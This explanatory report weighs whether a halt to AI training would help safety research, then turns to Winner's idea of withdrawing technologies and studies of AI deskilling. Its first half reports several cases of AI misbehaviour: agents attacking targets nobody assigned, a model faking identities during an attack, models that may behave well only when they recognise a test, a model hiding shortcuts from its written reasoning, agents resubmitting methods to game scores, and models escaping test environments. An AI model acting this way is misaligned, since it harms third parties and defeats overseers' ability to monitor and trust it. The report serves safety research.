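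In March 2023, all four reasons favored training bigger models because the existing ones were weak, but some no longer do. Constitutional AI works on models that companies already have, and researchers can study how models change with size across the wide range that now exists, though not beyond the largest. Current models also do many of the worrying things that Anthropic could then only anticipate. Direct evidence about models stronger than today's still requires new training, and to get it a company has to build the system it suspects of being dangerous.

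Anthropic recognized this trade-off. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It also wrote that if alignment looked close to unsolvable, it might favor putting people's efforts into safety research and "halting AI progress in the meantime".

Later in 2023, the AI researcher Nora Belrose used the argument against a pause. Belrose observed that nobody gets a complex system right at the first attempt. Engineers run it, find a fault, correct it and run it again. A pause would break this feedback loop by confining researchers to GPT-4 and weaker models, which Belrose thought developers could already align fairly well. As evidence, Belrose pointed to the years before GPT-3 came out in 2020. Alignment researchers then had no general-purpose model to experiment on, so they wrote theory, argued about philosophy and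 ran toy experiments. In Belrose's view, little of that work helped anyone align a real system, and some of it was misleading.

This history is good evidence that researchers need capable models, but weaker evidence that they need ever stronger ones, because a halt today would leave them with many models that nobody had before 2020. Belrose's opinion of GPT-4 doesn't apply to current models. The OpenAI agents that attacked targets nobody had given them were not well aligned, so researchers still have plenty of faults to work on through the feedback loop.

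Belrose also argued that alignment research and capability research are hard to separate, which is a bigger problem for a halt. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide the training, made language models better behaved and also far more useful. Anthropic noted that people in AI safety often debate whether developing it counted as safety research (the company believed that it did). By the estimates earlier in this report, a compute cap will loosen unless all capability research halts. Such a halt is also the most likely to stop useful safety work, since an inspector would have to decide whether each experiment counts as safety or capability research.

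### Why Amodei changed his answer

Amodei rejected a pause in 2023 because he could not see what researchers would do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks, so slowing down to study their alignment would have taught researchers little about aligning more capable systems.

Amodei now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". They sometimes deceive people or cheat while carrying out long tasks, so researchers can study these faults directly and test fixes. He believes that an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He still judges a delay by how much people can learn during it, but his answer has changed because the models have changed.

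Amodei still opposes a full stop. Besides AI's benefits and the danger from authoritarian states, he gave a third reason in November, his belief that AI can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He did not argue that researchers would run out of things to study, which would have conflicted with his earlier description of the supply as almost endless.

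A skeptic might say that this position is convenient for the head of an AI company, because it justifies every model his company has trained so far, and that in 2029 somebody could dismiss the models of 2026 as bacteria too. But the comparison with bacteria depended on specific things that the models of 2023 could not do, and current models do them. Future models may well develop faults that today's lack, and researchers could not study those faults during a halt, but that is a much smaller loss than missing the whole subject.

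### Lessons from frontier models

In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake human identities while attacking a real software project that had nothing to do with the test. Only a capable model could have shown this behavior. In one later variation of the scenario, researchers told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, and it attacked just as often. Yet when they asked it separately about such an attack, it often said the attack would be harmful. Ignorance therefore doesn't explain the behavior, and teaching the model what counts as harm probably wouldn't fix it.

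Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also stated more often that they were in a test. They may be better behaved in general, or only when they recognize an evaluation.

Nobody could have learned this by testing a model with a few billion weights, because such a model could not have carried out the attack. But Mythos 5 already existed, and its testers worked for a government, not for its developer. Only the comparison with newer models required further training.

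*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have overestimated its improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

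This accident supports the claim that researchers must keep training, since it would not have happened during a halt. However, the effect does not obviously require a new or larger model. If the halt allowed small training runs, researchers could deliberately apply the same penalty to an existing model that reasons in writing and observe the result. The Google run added evidence that the mistake occurs in practice at a leading company. A halt would reduce the number of such accidents, which would also leave researchers with fewer to learn from.

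The result also weakens a hopeful part of Belrose's case. Belrose argued that developers have a great advantage over parents and animal trainers because the training algorithm can change every weight in the network, which makes it very hard for a model to shield a bad plan from training. In Google's run the algorithm could also change every weight, but it made whatever changes lowered the penalty, including changes that led the model to leave its shortcuts unmentioned.

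### Ten repairs on small models

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to look for ways to fix faults in small open models, with roughly two to seven billion weights. They chose ten faults that public tests can already measure, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, and following instructions that someone has hidden in a document. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier papers, proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again.

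The score measured how far a method closed the gap between the original model and perfect behavior. Chen and colleagues combined results from three to five tests with a geometric mean, which lowers the score when results are uneven. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third, an ordinary average gives 40%, but the geometric mean is zero. The evaluation also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

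On all ten faults, the agents' best method beat the untreated model on a test the agents had never seen. It also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on the seven faults for which they had offered any. The researchers had up to eight hours each, and the agents overtook them after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favors the agents, because they could revise their methods and the researchers could not. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of it is luck. The team caught cheating in 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 attempts, usually an agent resubmitting the same method to try to get a better score.

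This kind of research would fit easily under a compute cap. At the chip speed used for the imaginary training run in the first section, a 30-minute experiment takes less than 10¹⁸ operations. All 1,601 experiments together would use about one twenty-thousandth of that run's compute, not counting the compute needed to run the agents. The agents used an existing model, so a halt to training would have left both the subjects and the researchers available.

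### Which repairs worked on larger models

Chen and colleagues applied the selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the originals, and the improvements persisted. In automated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, the treated models also did better than untreated ones on almost every fault.

That is encouraging, but a 4.7-fold increase in size is small. The imaginary frontier model in the first section has 200 billion weights, 100 times as many as the smallest models in the study. The team also ran two week-long searches on models with 32 and 72 billion weights, and the agents reduced all ten faults together. But because the agents started afresh on those models, their success is stronger evidence that the procedure works on larger models than that repairs found on small models would carry over.

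The same goes for the team's trial near the frontier. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used some 2,400 training examples and raised the early version's score on an automated behavior audit to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, with its full alignment training, scored 72%. So a weaker model largely aligned a somewhat stronger one, at least on ten known faults. But Sonnet 5 wrote new examples for that model and could not introduce new training methods, so the trial didn't test whether the small-model methods would have worked.

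Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning afterward, which developers use to turn models into agents. They expect the procedure to have trouble with faults that have no test yet, either because the faults are new at the frontier or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Other faults may appear only when an agent works for days, so each experiment on them would also take days.

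A sensible research program would therefore use both frontier and small models. Researchers would find faults in frontier models, where they occur, and develop repairs on small ones, where each attempt takes little compute. They would then check the repairs on a frontier model. During a halt to training, they could do this only for the faults of existing models.

### What evaluators still can't rule out

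METR's reviews of Anthropic suggest that researchers are far from understanding current models well, so they would not soon run out of work during a halt.

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It thought they were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and it expected little harm from their known faults. It thought it very unlikely that a model had a severe, pervasive fault that no one had noticed, and it expected monitoring and other safeguards to help if one did. Anthropic also listed ways it could be wrong, such as important capabilities changing suddenly with scale or models recognizing tests more often than it believed.

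Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

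Limited capability is the one protection that further training is certain to weaken. While a halt holds capability roughly where it is, researchers can work on the protections that METR found inadequate. If development continues, they have to improve those protections at least as fast as the models improve.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR's access has since improved a good deal. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team. As 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, Anthropic also provided company hardware and office space, and it cannot veto the publication of their analysis.

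Uncertainty remained even with better access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive unpublished data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

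These reviews also bear on the claim that only the builders can do safety research. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed AI agents used internally at four participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Outsiders can evidently do serious work on frontier models, but they need the builder's permission, and much of what they want to know is in the builder's records. A company that no longer expected to release a new model might lose interest in paying to provide that access, but a government that imposed a halt could require companies to keep providing it.

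### When extra time is worth most

If researchers learn more from some models than from others, a year's halt is worth more at some stages of development than at others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped develop the race model in the previous section, builds a timing model around this idea in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He asks when people alive today should want developers to launch artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Waiting makes the launch safer, but people die of age and disease in the meantime. Bostrom compares the choice to a heart patient's decision about when to have a risky operation.

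The simplest version with safety progress has four variables:

- m₀ is the yearly death rate without AGI. Bostrom sets it at 1/40, since people alive today have about 40 years left on average.
- m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch. Bostrom assumes that medicine would then keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which gives a rate of 1/1,400.
- p₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
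- r is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance, so that after t years it is p₀e^(−rt).

Expected remaining life is greatest if developers launch when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is 0.105 and the threshold is 18.6%. Developers who start at 20% risk should then wait eight months. The same formula gives the other waiting times in this table.

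| Yearly reduction in risk | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

A long wait makes sense only when safety improves at a moderate rate. If safety hardly improves, people die during the wait and little is gained, and if it improves quickly, a short wait is enough.

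Bostrom doubts that safety research would progress at a steady rate. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its predecessors. Once they have AGI, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their own work, so Bostrom expects a burst of progress that he calls a "safety windfall". In one set of assumptions, risk falls at 5% a year before AGI. Afterward, it falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for the next five years, and 2% from then on.

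Take a starting risk of 20% and compare pauses of different lengths before and after that point.

| Pause | Risk at launch |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 1.3 years, before AGI exists | 18.7% |
| Ten years, before AGI exists | 12.0% |
| 0.3 years, after AGI exists | 13.9% |
| 1.3 years, after AGI exists | 10.5% |
| 2.6 years, after AGI exists | 9.8% |

A pause of 1.3 years at the right moment does more than ten years at the wrong one. Doubling it to 2.6 years barely helps. Among the scenarios in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best pause is accordingly 1.3 years if AGI is available now and the risk starts at 20% or 50%. It is under four months if the risk starts at 5%. (These scenarios also allow for people's preference for earlier benefits, a better quality of life after AGI, and caution about gambling with long lives.)

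In the model, the best plan can even be to speed up first. If AGI is five years away and the starting risk is 20%, developers should skip those five years of slow progress, if that is possible, and then pause for 1.3 years with the finished system. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the starting risk is 80%, developers should instead take the full five years and then wait another 2.2 years.

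Bostrom does not claim that the analysis supports any particular policy, and several of its assumptions favor an early launch. For example, it counts only people who already exist. Someone who also cares about future generations would see a catastrophe as a far greater loss and should accept a longer wait. The rates of safety progress are also assumptions. Bostrom chose them to represent the idea of a windfall, so they aren't evidence that one will occur.

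The model also assumes that AGI can cause a disaster only at launch. Yet in the summer of 2026, AI models from several developers got out of their internal test environments. If researchers must keep a dangerous system running to study it, the pause itself is risky. In the example above, a 1.3-year pause lowers the risk at launch from 20% to 10.5%, but an 11% chance of catastrophe during the pause would cancel that gain.

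Bostrom and Amodei would also place the present at different points in this model. Bostrom's slow early rate assumes that researchers can learn only a moderate amount from AGI's predecessors. If Amodei is right about current models, part of the windfall is already available. Suppose researchers could reduce the risk by 25% a year with the models they have. A 1.3-year halt now would then lower it from 20% to 13.8%, more than four times the reduction in the table. Bostrom's pause and Plan C both require a company to stop when it has the most to lose by stopping. A halt now would come before that point, and researchers would not need to study a more dangerous system first.

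Bostrom warns that pausing too early can discredit later pauses, because people may conclude that the first one achieved nothing. This would have been a serious worry in 2023, but it is less serious now because researchers have known faults to work on and can show whether they have repaired them.

### Where the lessons might fail

Everyone in this debate relies to some extent on weaker models to learn about stronger ones. This may stop working when it matters most, because researchers can't observe what a model that is unable to take control would do if it were able. If training has produced a model that behaves well only as long as bad behavior would fail, its successors will pass the same tests until developers build one strong enough to succeed.

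Anthropic wrote in 2023, in the same document that argued for working at the frontier, that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. It also compared the evaluator to a chess novice, who finds it very hard to spot a grandmaster's bad moves, while the grandmaster easily spots the novice's.

Passing safety tests is evidence of good intentions only if a model with bad intentions would sometimes fail them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is hiding bad intentions. If it would hide them perfectly, the chance is still 10% after it passes 20 tests. If it would have a 5% chance of giving itself away in each test, 20 passes reduce the chance to just under 4%. The more reliably a model recognizes tests, the closer researchers come to the first case. This is why the newer Claude models' remarks about being tested are bad news, even though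 those models attacked less often.

Critics of a halt want developers to advance in small steps, so that the last safe model resembles the first dangerous one. That helps if faults grow gradually with capability. But if a fault appears only when a model has the opportunity to cause harm, even a small step can provide that opportunity, and a good record up to that step is weak evidence that the next model is safe. Supporters who want to spend a halt repairing today's models face the same problem, since a repair that works on every existing model may fail on the first one that could do real damage.

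Researchers can study how to detect hidden faults without training stronger models. One team can train a fault into an existing model and ask another team to find it. The teams could learn which detection methods work and how often they fail. Anthropic already bases part of its case for the safety of its models on experience with training processes it designed to be adversarial. Researchers still wouldn't know whether a method that finds a planted fault in one of today's models would find a fault that arose by itself in a model better at concealing it.

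## Winner's method of taking a technology out of use to study it

Langdon Winner wanted people to give up a technology for a while to see how it had changed them and their work. Researchers who study AI models learn about the models' faults, but much less about the people who use them. Tests of a model would not detect that a programmer had forgotten how to find a bug alone, or that an office had lost the last employee who remembered how the work was done before AI.

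Winner describes this method in the last pages of *Autonomous Technology* (1977), a book about the idea that technology has escaped human control. He recommended there that designers involve the people who will live with a system, make it intelligible to nonexperts, keep it easy to change, and avoid making people dependent on it. But he found such advice less than compelling, because existing technologies already take up the space and the resources, and nobody knew how to build a different kind. The counterculture of the 1960s had hoped to escape by raising its consciousness, but in Winner's account, managers began to wear bell-bottoms while the basic structures of life stayed the same.

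### Disconnecting in order to learn

Winner argued that people treat a working technological system as a permanent fixture, even though they add new systems and eventually junk some old ones. He was responding to the chemist Glenn Seaborg, who had chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission. Winner called it almost pure fantasy to claim, as Seaborg did, that people can tear down or modify technology at will because it is a human construction.

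Winner still thought Seaborg's idea had some merit if people took a system apart to study it. He proposed this "not as a solution in itself but as a method of inquiry" and named it epistemological Luddism, or Luddism for the sake of knowledge. People would temporarily disconnect a technology they considered a problem, find out what it had been doing for them or to them, and use that knowledge to design something better. He wrote that this would be unnecessary if the information were obvious. But he compared modern people to the sleepwalker in the silent film *The Cabinet of Dr. Caligari*, and thought that only a fairly drastic step would get them to ask the important questions.

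The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. Winner had some sympathy for them. In his account, they asked whether a new machine improved both the product and the work, and opposed it if it did not. But he did not propose smashing machines, and he ruled out any act that would endanger someone's life or safety.

The machinery itself interested him less than the habits around it. He listed three things to examine:

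1. How people depend on a particular kind of apparatus, and what regular behavior they build around it.
2. How techniques of efficient organization shape people's relationships with one another.
3. How large technological networks shape everyday life.

Cars illustrate all three. A commuter who lives far from work can't get there without one. Neighbors who drive everywhere seldom meet on the pavement. Once most people drive, developers put shops where people can't walk to them, which affects even those who have never owned a car.

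Winner then suggested three ways to do this. In the simplest, a group of people agree in advance to give up a device for a time. He expected them to go through something like an addict's withdrawal, and wanted them to record every need, habit and discomfort that emerged as the data. Afterward, the group would decide whether to take the device back, and on what terms. He thought giving up the car, the television or the telephone would make a fruitful experiment.

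People who want to reform a factory, school, business or public agency might also disconnect a crucial link in its organization and study the results. Winner admitted that the most likely result was "some variety of chaos and confusion". He thought it might be better to have this in the open, where people could ask what the institution was for and whether they could do anything better than reconnect everything.

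The last procedure requires no direct action, and Winner considered it by far the most significant. People would stop repairing systems that were already failing. He had in mind freeways, suburbs, water supplies and sewers, where he thought society spends enormous sums just to keep a minimum of order.

This procedure fits poorly with the rest of Winner's method. A city that lets its sewers fail can't reconnect them after a month, and its residents have not agreed to the trial. Some of them will also fall ill, which breaks his rule about safety. The other two procedures are more promising, and the trials closest to Winner's proposal resemble them.

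### What has to be in place

The method requires a system that people already use enough to have formed habits around it. Without those habits, withdrawing the system would reveal nothing, so the method is hard to apply to a technology still in development. The disconnection also has to be temporary, because a permanent one would commit people to a change before they know whether they want it.

Somebody must observe people during the withdrawal, and preferably before it too. Winner discusses recording people's reactions during a withdrawal at length but says nothing about measuring their lives beforehand. This omission matters because people who have used a device for ten years may not remember accurately how they managed without it.

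Finally, people must be free to rebuild differently. An office might learn during a week without email that half its messages were pointless. But if its clients and head office insist on the old system, the staff will return to it, though with a better understanding of its problems. Winner wanted to use such knowledge to design new arrangements, so a disconnection that can only end in full restoration serves only part of his purpose.

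In *Epistemological Luddism* (2021), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann reads the proposal as a call for small experiments that jolt people out of their habits. He quotes a 2020 interview in which Winner recommends "tiny, modest steps", such as doing without one crucial part of the technological system for a week or a month. Winner had given his students this exercise for years. They chose a technology they depended on, disconnected from it for a week, and wrote down what they noticed for class discussion.

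Nordmann is most interested in the moment when two ways of living come into view together. Winner once saw a whale and a nuclear reactor side by side on the California coast, and Nordmann treats that sight as a thought experiment of the same kind. He connects it with the critic Walter Benjamin's idea of the dialectical image, in which two worlds that don't fit together appear in one picture and make a familiar arrangement look questionable. He also describes the coronavirus pandemic as Luddism on a large scale, because it tested the limits of technological ways of life that had seemed well established.

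On this reading, people could learn a good deal without switching anything off. A striking contrast may be enough to make someone ask whether a city needs so many cars. Imagining a contrast is less useful when people are mistaken about themselves, because what they imagine rests on the same mistaken beliefs. The pandemic has a different weakness as an experiment. It stopped flights and emptied offices, but it also brought illness, fear and closed schools, so nobody could attribute what people felt that year to the missing flights.

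### The cost of losing something suddenly

One objection to Winner's comparison with addiction is that suffering without something shows dependence on it, but not whether the person would be better off without it. Diabetics without insulin suffer too. Similarly, chaos in an office that has lost its software shows how much harm a sudden loss does, which may be very different from the software's value.

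Some invented figures make the difference clear. An office handles 100 cases a week by hand. After it adopts new software it handles 130. Ten years later the software fails, and in the following week the staff manage only 80. Call these three levels A, B and C:

gain from adopting the software = B − A = 30

loss when it fails = B − C = 50

The loss exceeds the gain by A − C, or 20 cases, because the staff have forgotten the old procedures and thrown away the paper forms. An observer who saw only the failure would overestimate the software's benefit by two-thirds.

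Winner could reply that the extra 20 cases are what he was looking for. They measure dependence, the first item on his list, and the office could not have seen them while the software worked. The objection therefore rules out removing a technology to measure its value, but not removing it to study dependence.

If C climbs from 80 to 100 within a month, the staff were out of practice, but if it stays at 80, the office has lost something it can't easily get back. A trial should therefore last long enough to distinguish these cases, and it needs either a record of A or a comparison group that never had the technology.

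### What people expect to miss

Economists have come close to Winner's first procedure by paying people to leave Facebook. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned some people to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm election. Those who left spent less time online, and more time watching television alone and socializing with family and friends. They knew less about the news and held less polarized political views. Their well-being improved, and they used Facebook much less after the experiment ended.

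Participants needed to be paid an average of $180 to give up Facebook for a month, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. After a month without it, the value they placed on it had fallen by $14 to $18, or about 8% to 10%. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual measures of such a service's benefit to consumers may overstate it. People who use Facebook every day have little chance to discover this, because they can only guess what a month without it would be like.

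The price fell only modestly, though. Participants said they missed Facebook, and even afterward they valued it at more than $160 a month. Measuring only their well-being would have made leaving look like an easy decision, while measuring only the price would have suggested that Facebook was doing them a great deal of good.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) reports a later pair of experiments that partly address the objection about sudden loss. People left one of the two services for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, while a comparison group left for only the first week. Both groups therefore went through the first days without the service, and the difference between them comes from the later weeks. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for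 Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. These effects are small, since the larger one would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

These experiments meet most of Winner's conditions. The participants agreed in advance, had long-standing habits, left for a fixed time, and could decide what to do afterward. But each left a network that nearly everyone else was still using. A person whose friends organize parties on Facebook will miss some of them by leaving alone. If a whole town left together, people would find another way to send invitations. The experiments can't show what that town would be like, so they reveal little about the third item on Winner's list. The weeks before an election are also an unusual time to stop reading political posts, and people may feel better for reasons that wouldn't apply at other times.

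### Good results that conceal a loss of skill

Hospitals and schools offer a different kind of evidence, because their AI tools improve the visible results of people's work. The question is whether people still work as well without them.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced such a system in late 2021. As part of a larger trial, the system switched on automatically on some days and off on others. This let the researchers compare examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after.

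The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Before they started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterward, on days when it was off, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those patients. The margin of error is wide, and the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

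The Norwegian study *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to Winner's design. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Before the trial, seven of them had done no more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and the other six had done more. The Norwegian figures count patients with a polyp of at least five millimeters, while the Polish figures use a different measure, so the rows of the table can't be compared with each other.

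| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The Polish row shows why records from before the technology matter. If a hospital had started recording detection rates only after the AI arrived, it would have found 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without, and concluded that AI improved detection by 2.9 points. Compared with the months before, detection with AI was 3.1 points lower, though that difference could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that earlier trials had the same problem, and that AI may have looked good in them partly because doctors who were used to it did worse on the days without it. Such a decline would stay hidden as long as doctors kept using the AI.

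Establishing why detection fell is much harder. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on 1 January 2022, so the centers could take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between two periods of about the same length, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully, regardless of AI. The researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent looking, which would have helped to test this explanation. The later patients were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but the drop remained after adjusting for age and sex. A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that seasonal variation could explain some of the change.

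The study also did not show that patients were harmed. Doctors found about six advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, per hundred examinations in both periods. The drop was also very uneven, and was largest at the two centers that started with the highest detection rates. Doctors there may have had more skill to lose, or their rates may have been unusually high that autumn and then returned to normal.

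In Norway, detection after the AI was removed did not differ significantly from detection before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues plausibly suggest that the Polish doctors, who still had AI on other days, may have paid less attention when it was off. The Norwegian doctors had lost it altogether and had to rely on themselves again. If this explains the difference, the loss of skill in Poland might disappear soon after AI was withdrawn completely, and a hospital that tested its doctors only on occasional days without AI would overestimate the damage.

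But the Norwegian trial may also have missed a real loss of skill. On average, the less experienced doctors did their last-phase examinations 17 months after their first-phase ones, so ordinary practice could have made up for any skill they had lost by using the AI. Three of the seven did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%, almost as large as the Polish one, is still within the margin of error, so the results of the two studies may be consistent.

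The strongest evidence that help can hide a loss comes from a high school in Turkey. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand students over four 90-minute mathematics sessions in the autumn of 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practiced on a set of problems and then took an exam on very similar problems without help. The researchers assigned each class to one of three kinds of practice. Some students had only their books and notes. Others could also use GPT Base, a chat program that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and worked much like ChatGPT. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had the correct solutions, the teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

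| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

Students with GPT Base did 48% better in practice than those with only books, but 17% worse in the exam. They did not think they had learned less or done worse. Their practice work would have pleased both them and a teacher, and the problem showed up only in the exam.

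One possible explanation is that GPT Base taught students wrong methods, since it gave the right answer only about half the time. But its errors on a practice problem explained little of the damage on the matching exam problem. The message students sent most often was "What is the answer?" Bastani and colleagues therefore think that students mainly used GPT Base as a crutch and skipped the thinking that the practice was for.

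This experiment also came closer than the others to what Winner wanted, because it tested a different design. GPT Tutor used the same model and the same chat window, but students who had practiced with it did about as well in the exam as those who had used only books and notes, though they believed it had helped them do better. So the harm came largely from how the tool gave help, and a school that discovered the harm could change the tool without giving it up.

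However, these students had used the tool for only part of a lesson before losing it, not for years. The experiment shows what they failed to learn during practice, but not whether adults forget skills they already have or how long the deficit lasts. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports a related effect from randomized trials with 1,222 people. After working with AI on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension, participants did worse without it and were more likely to give up. Liu suggests that they had come to expect immediate answers. If that is right, some of what looks like lost ability after a withdrawal is lost patience, which people may recover faster.

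The US Federal Aviation Administration has acted on this kind of knowledge. Bastani and colleagues mention that the agency recommended that pilots use the autopilot less, so that they could still fly safely when it failed. Planes kept their autopilots, and pilots regularly fly without them. Hospitals could likewise use days without AI to give doctors practice and regularly check their skill.

### A country without ChatGPT

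At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. OpenAI made changes, and Italians regained access about four weeks later. Nobody planned the ban as an experiment, but it removed one tool from a whole country at once. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, recorded what many Italian programmers did before, during and after the ban.

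Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared GitHub users in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain, over 36,000 people in all, during the four working days before Italy's ChatGPT ban and the four after it began. Overall, the ban made no significant difference to whether Italians produced anything on a given day. But less experienced users, meaning those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, became more productive without ChatGPT. In the first two working days of the ban, they were about 10% more likely to produce something, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed.

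The ban did affect the routine task of closing issues, which means dealing with reported bugs or requests. On an average day about 1.4% of users closed an issue, and the ban lowered that share by almost half a percentage point, or roughly a third.

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied the same ban and reached a different conclusion. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, four during it and four after. Output among users in Italy fell by 6.4% during the ban, and novices' productivity had benefited most from ChatGPT.

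Part of the disagreement comes from what each team counted. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a user had produced anything that day, so a programmer who went from ten changes to eight would look unaffected. Bonabi and colleagues added up the changes, proposals and new projects. In an early version of their paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky preferred a different measure, the number of finished versions that users released to the public. A programmer's output has no single natural unit, and a tool that writes code quickly may raise some counts without improving the software.

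The length of observation also matters, because four days can show the initial shock but not how people adjust to it. The longer study gives a rough picture of what happened next. Compared with the last week before the ban, Italian output was down by 7.9% in the first week, 2.9% in the second, 0.7% in the third and 7.4% in the fourth. The first three figures are what we would expect if the effect of a sudden loss faded as people found other ways to work, but the fourth doesn't fit. Italy had a public holiday on the Tuesday of that week, and the study's adjustment for working days would not account for people who also took the Monday off. But Portugal had the same holiday, so this may not explain much. Only the drops in the first and fourth weeks stand out clearly from chance variation.

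After ChatGPT came back, Italians also reviewed other people's code, reported issues and joined discussions 9.6% more than they had before the ban. Bonabi and colleagues attribute this to time that ChatGPT freed up. But Italians already had ChatGPT before the ban, so access alone can't explain the increase. They may have been catching up on postponed work, or a month without the tool may have changed how they used it, as a month away from Facebook did for the people in Allcott's experiment. The second explanation would support Winner's method, but the data aren't enough to tell which is right.

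The ban was also fairly easy to get around. Searches for tools that disguise a user's location jumped when it began, and programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology. So the ban shows what happened when one AI tool became inconvenient to use, but not how Italian programmers would have managed without any AI. It also took place when most of them had known ChatGPT for no more than four months. Programmers who now leave much of their coding to AI agents would presumably find the same ban far more disruptive.

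### Withdrawals without an experiment

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, where many people had been talking to it for over a year. The company considered the new model better in most ways, but many users were upset, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and Sam Altman acknowledged that the company had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people.

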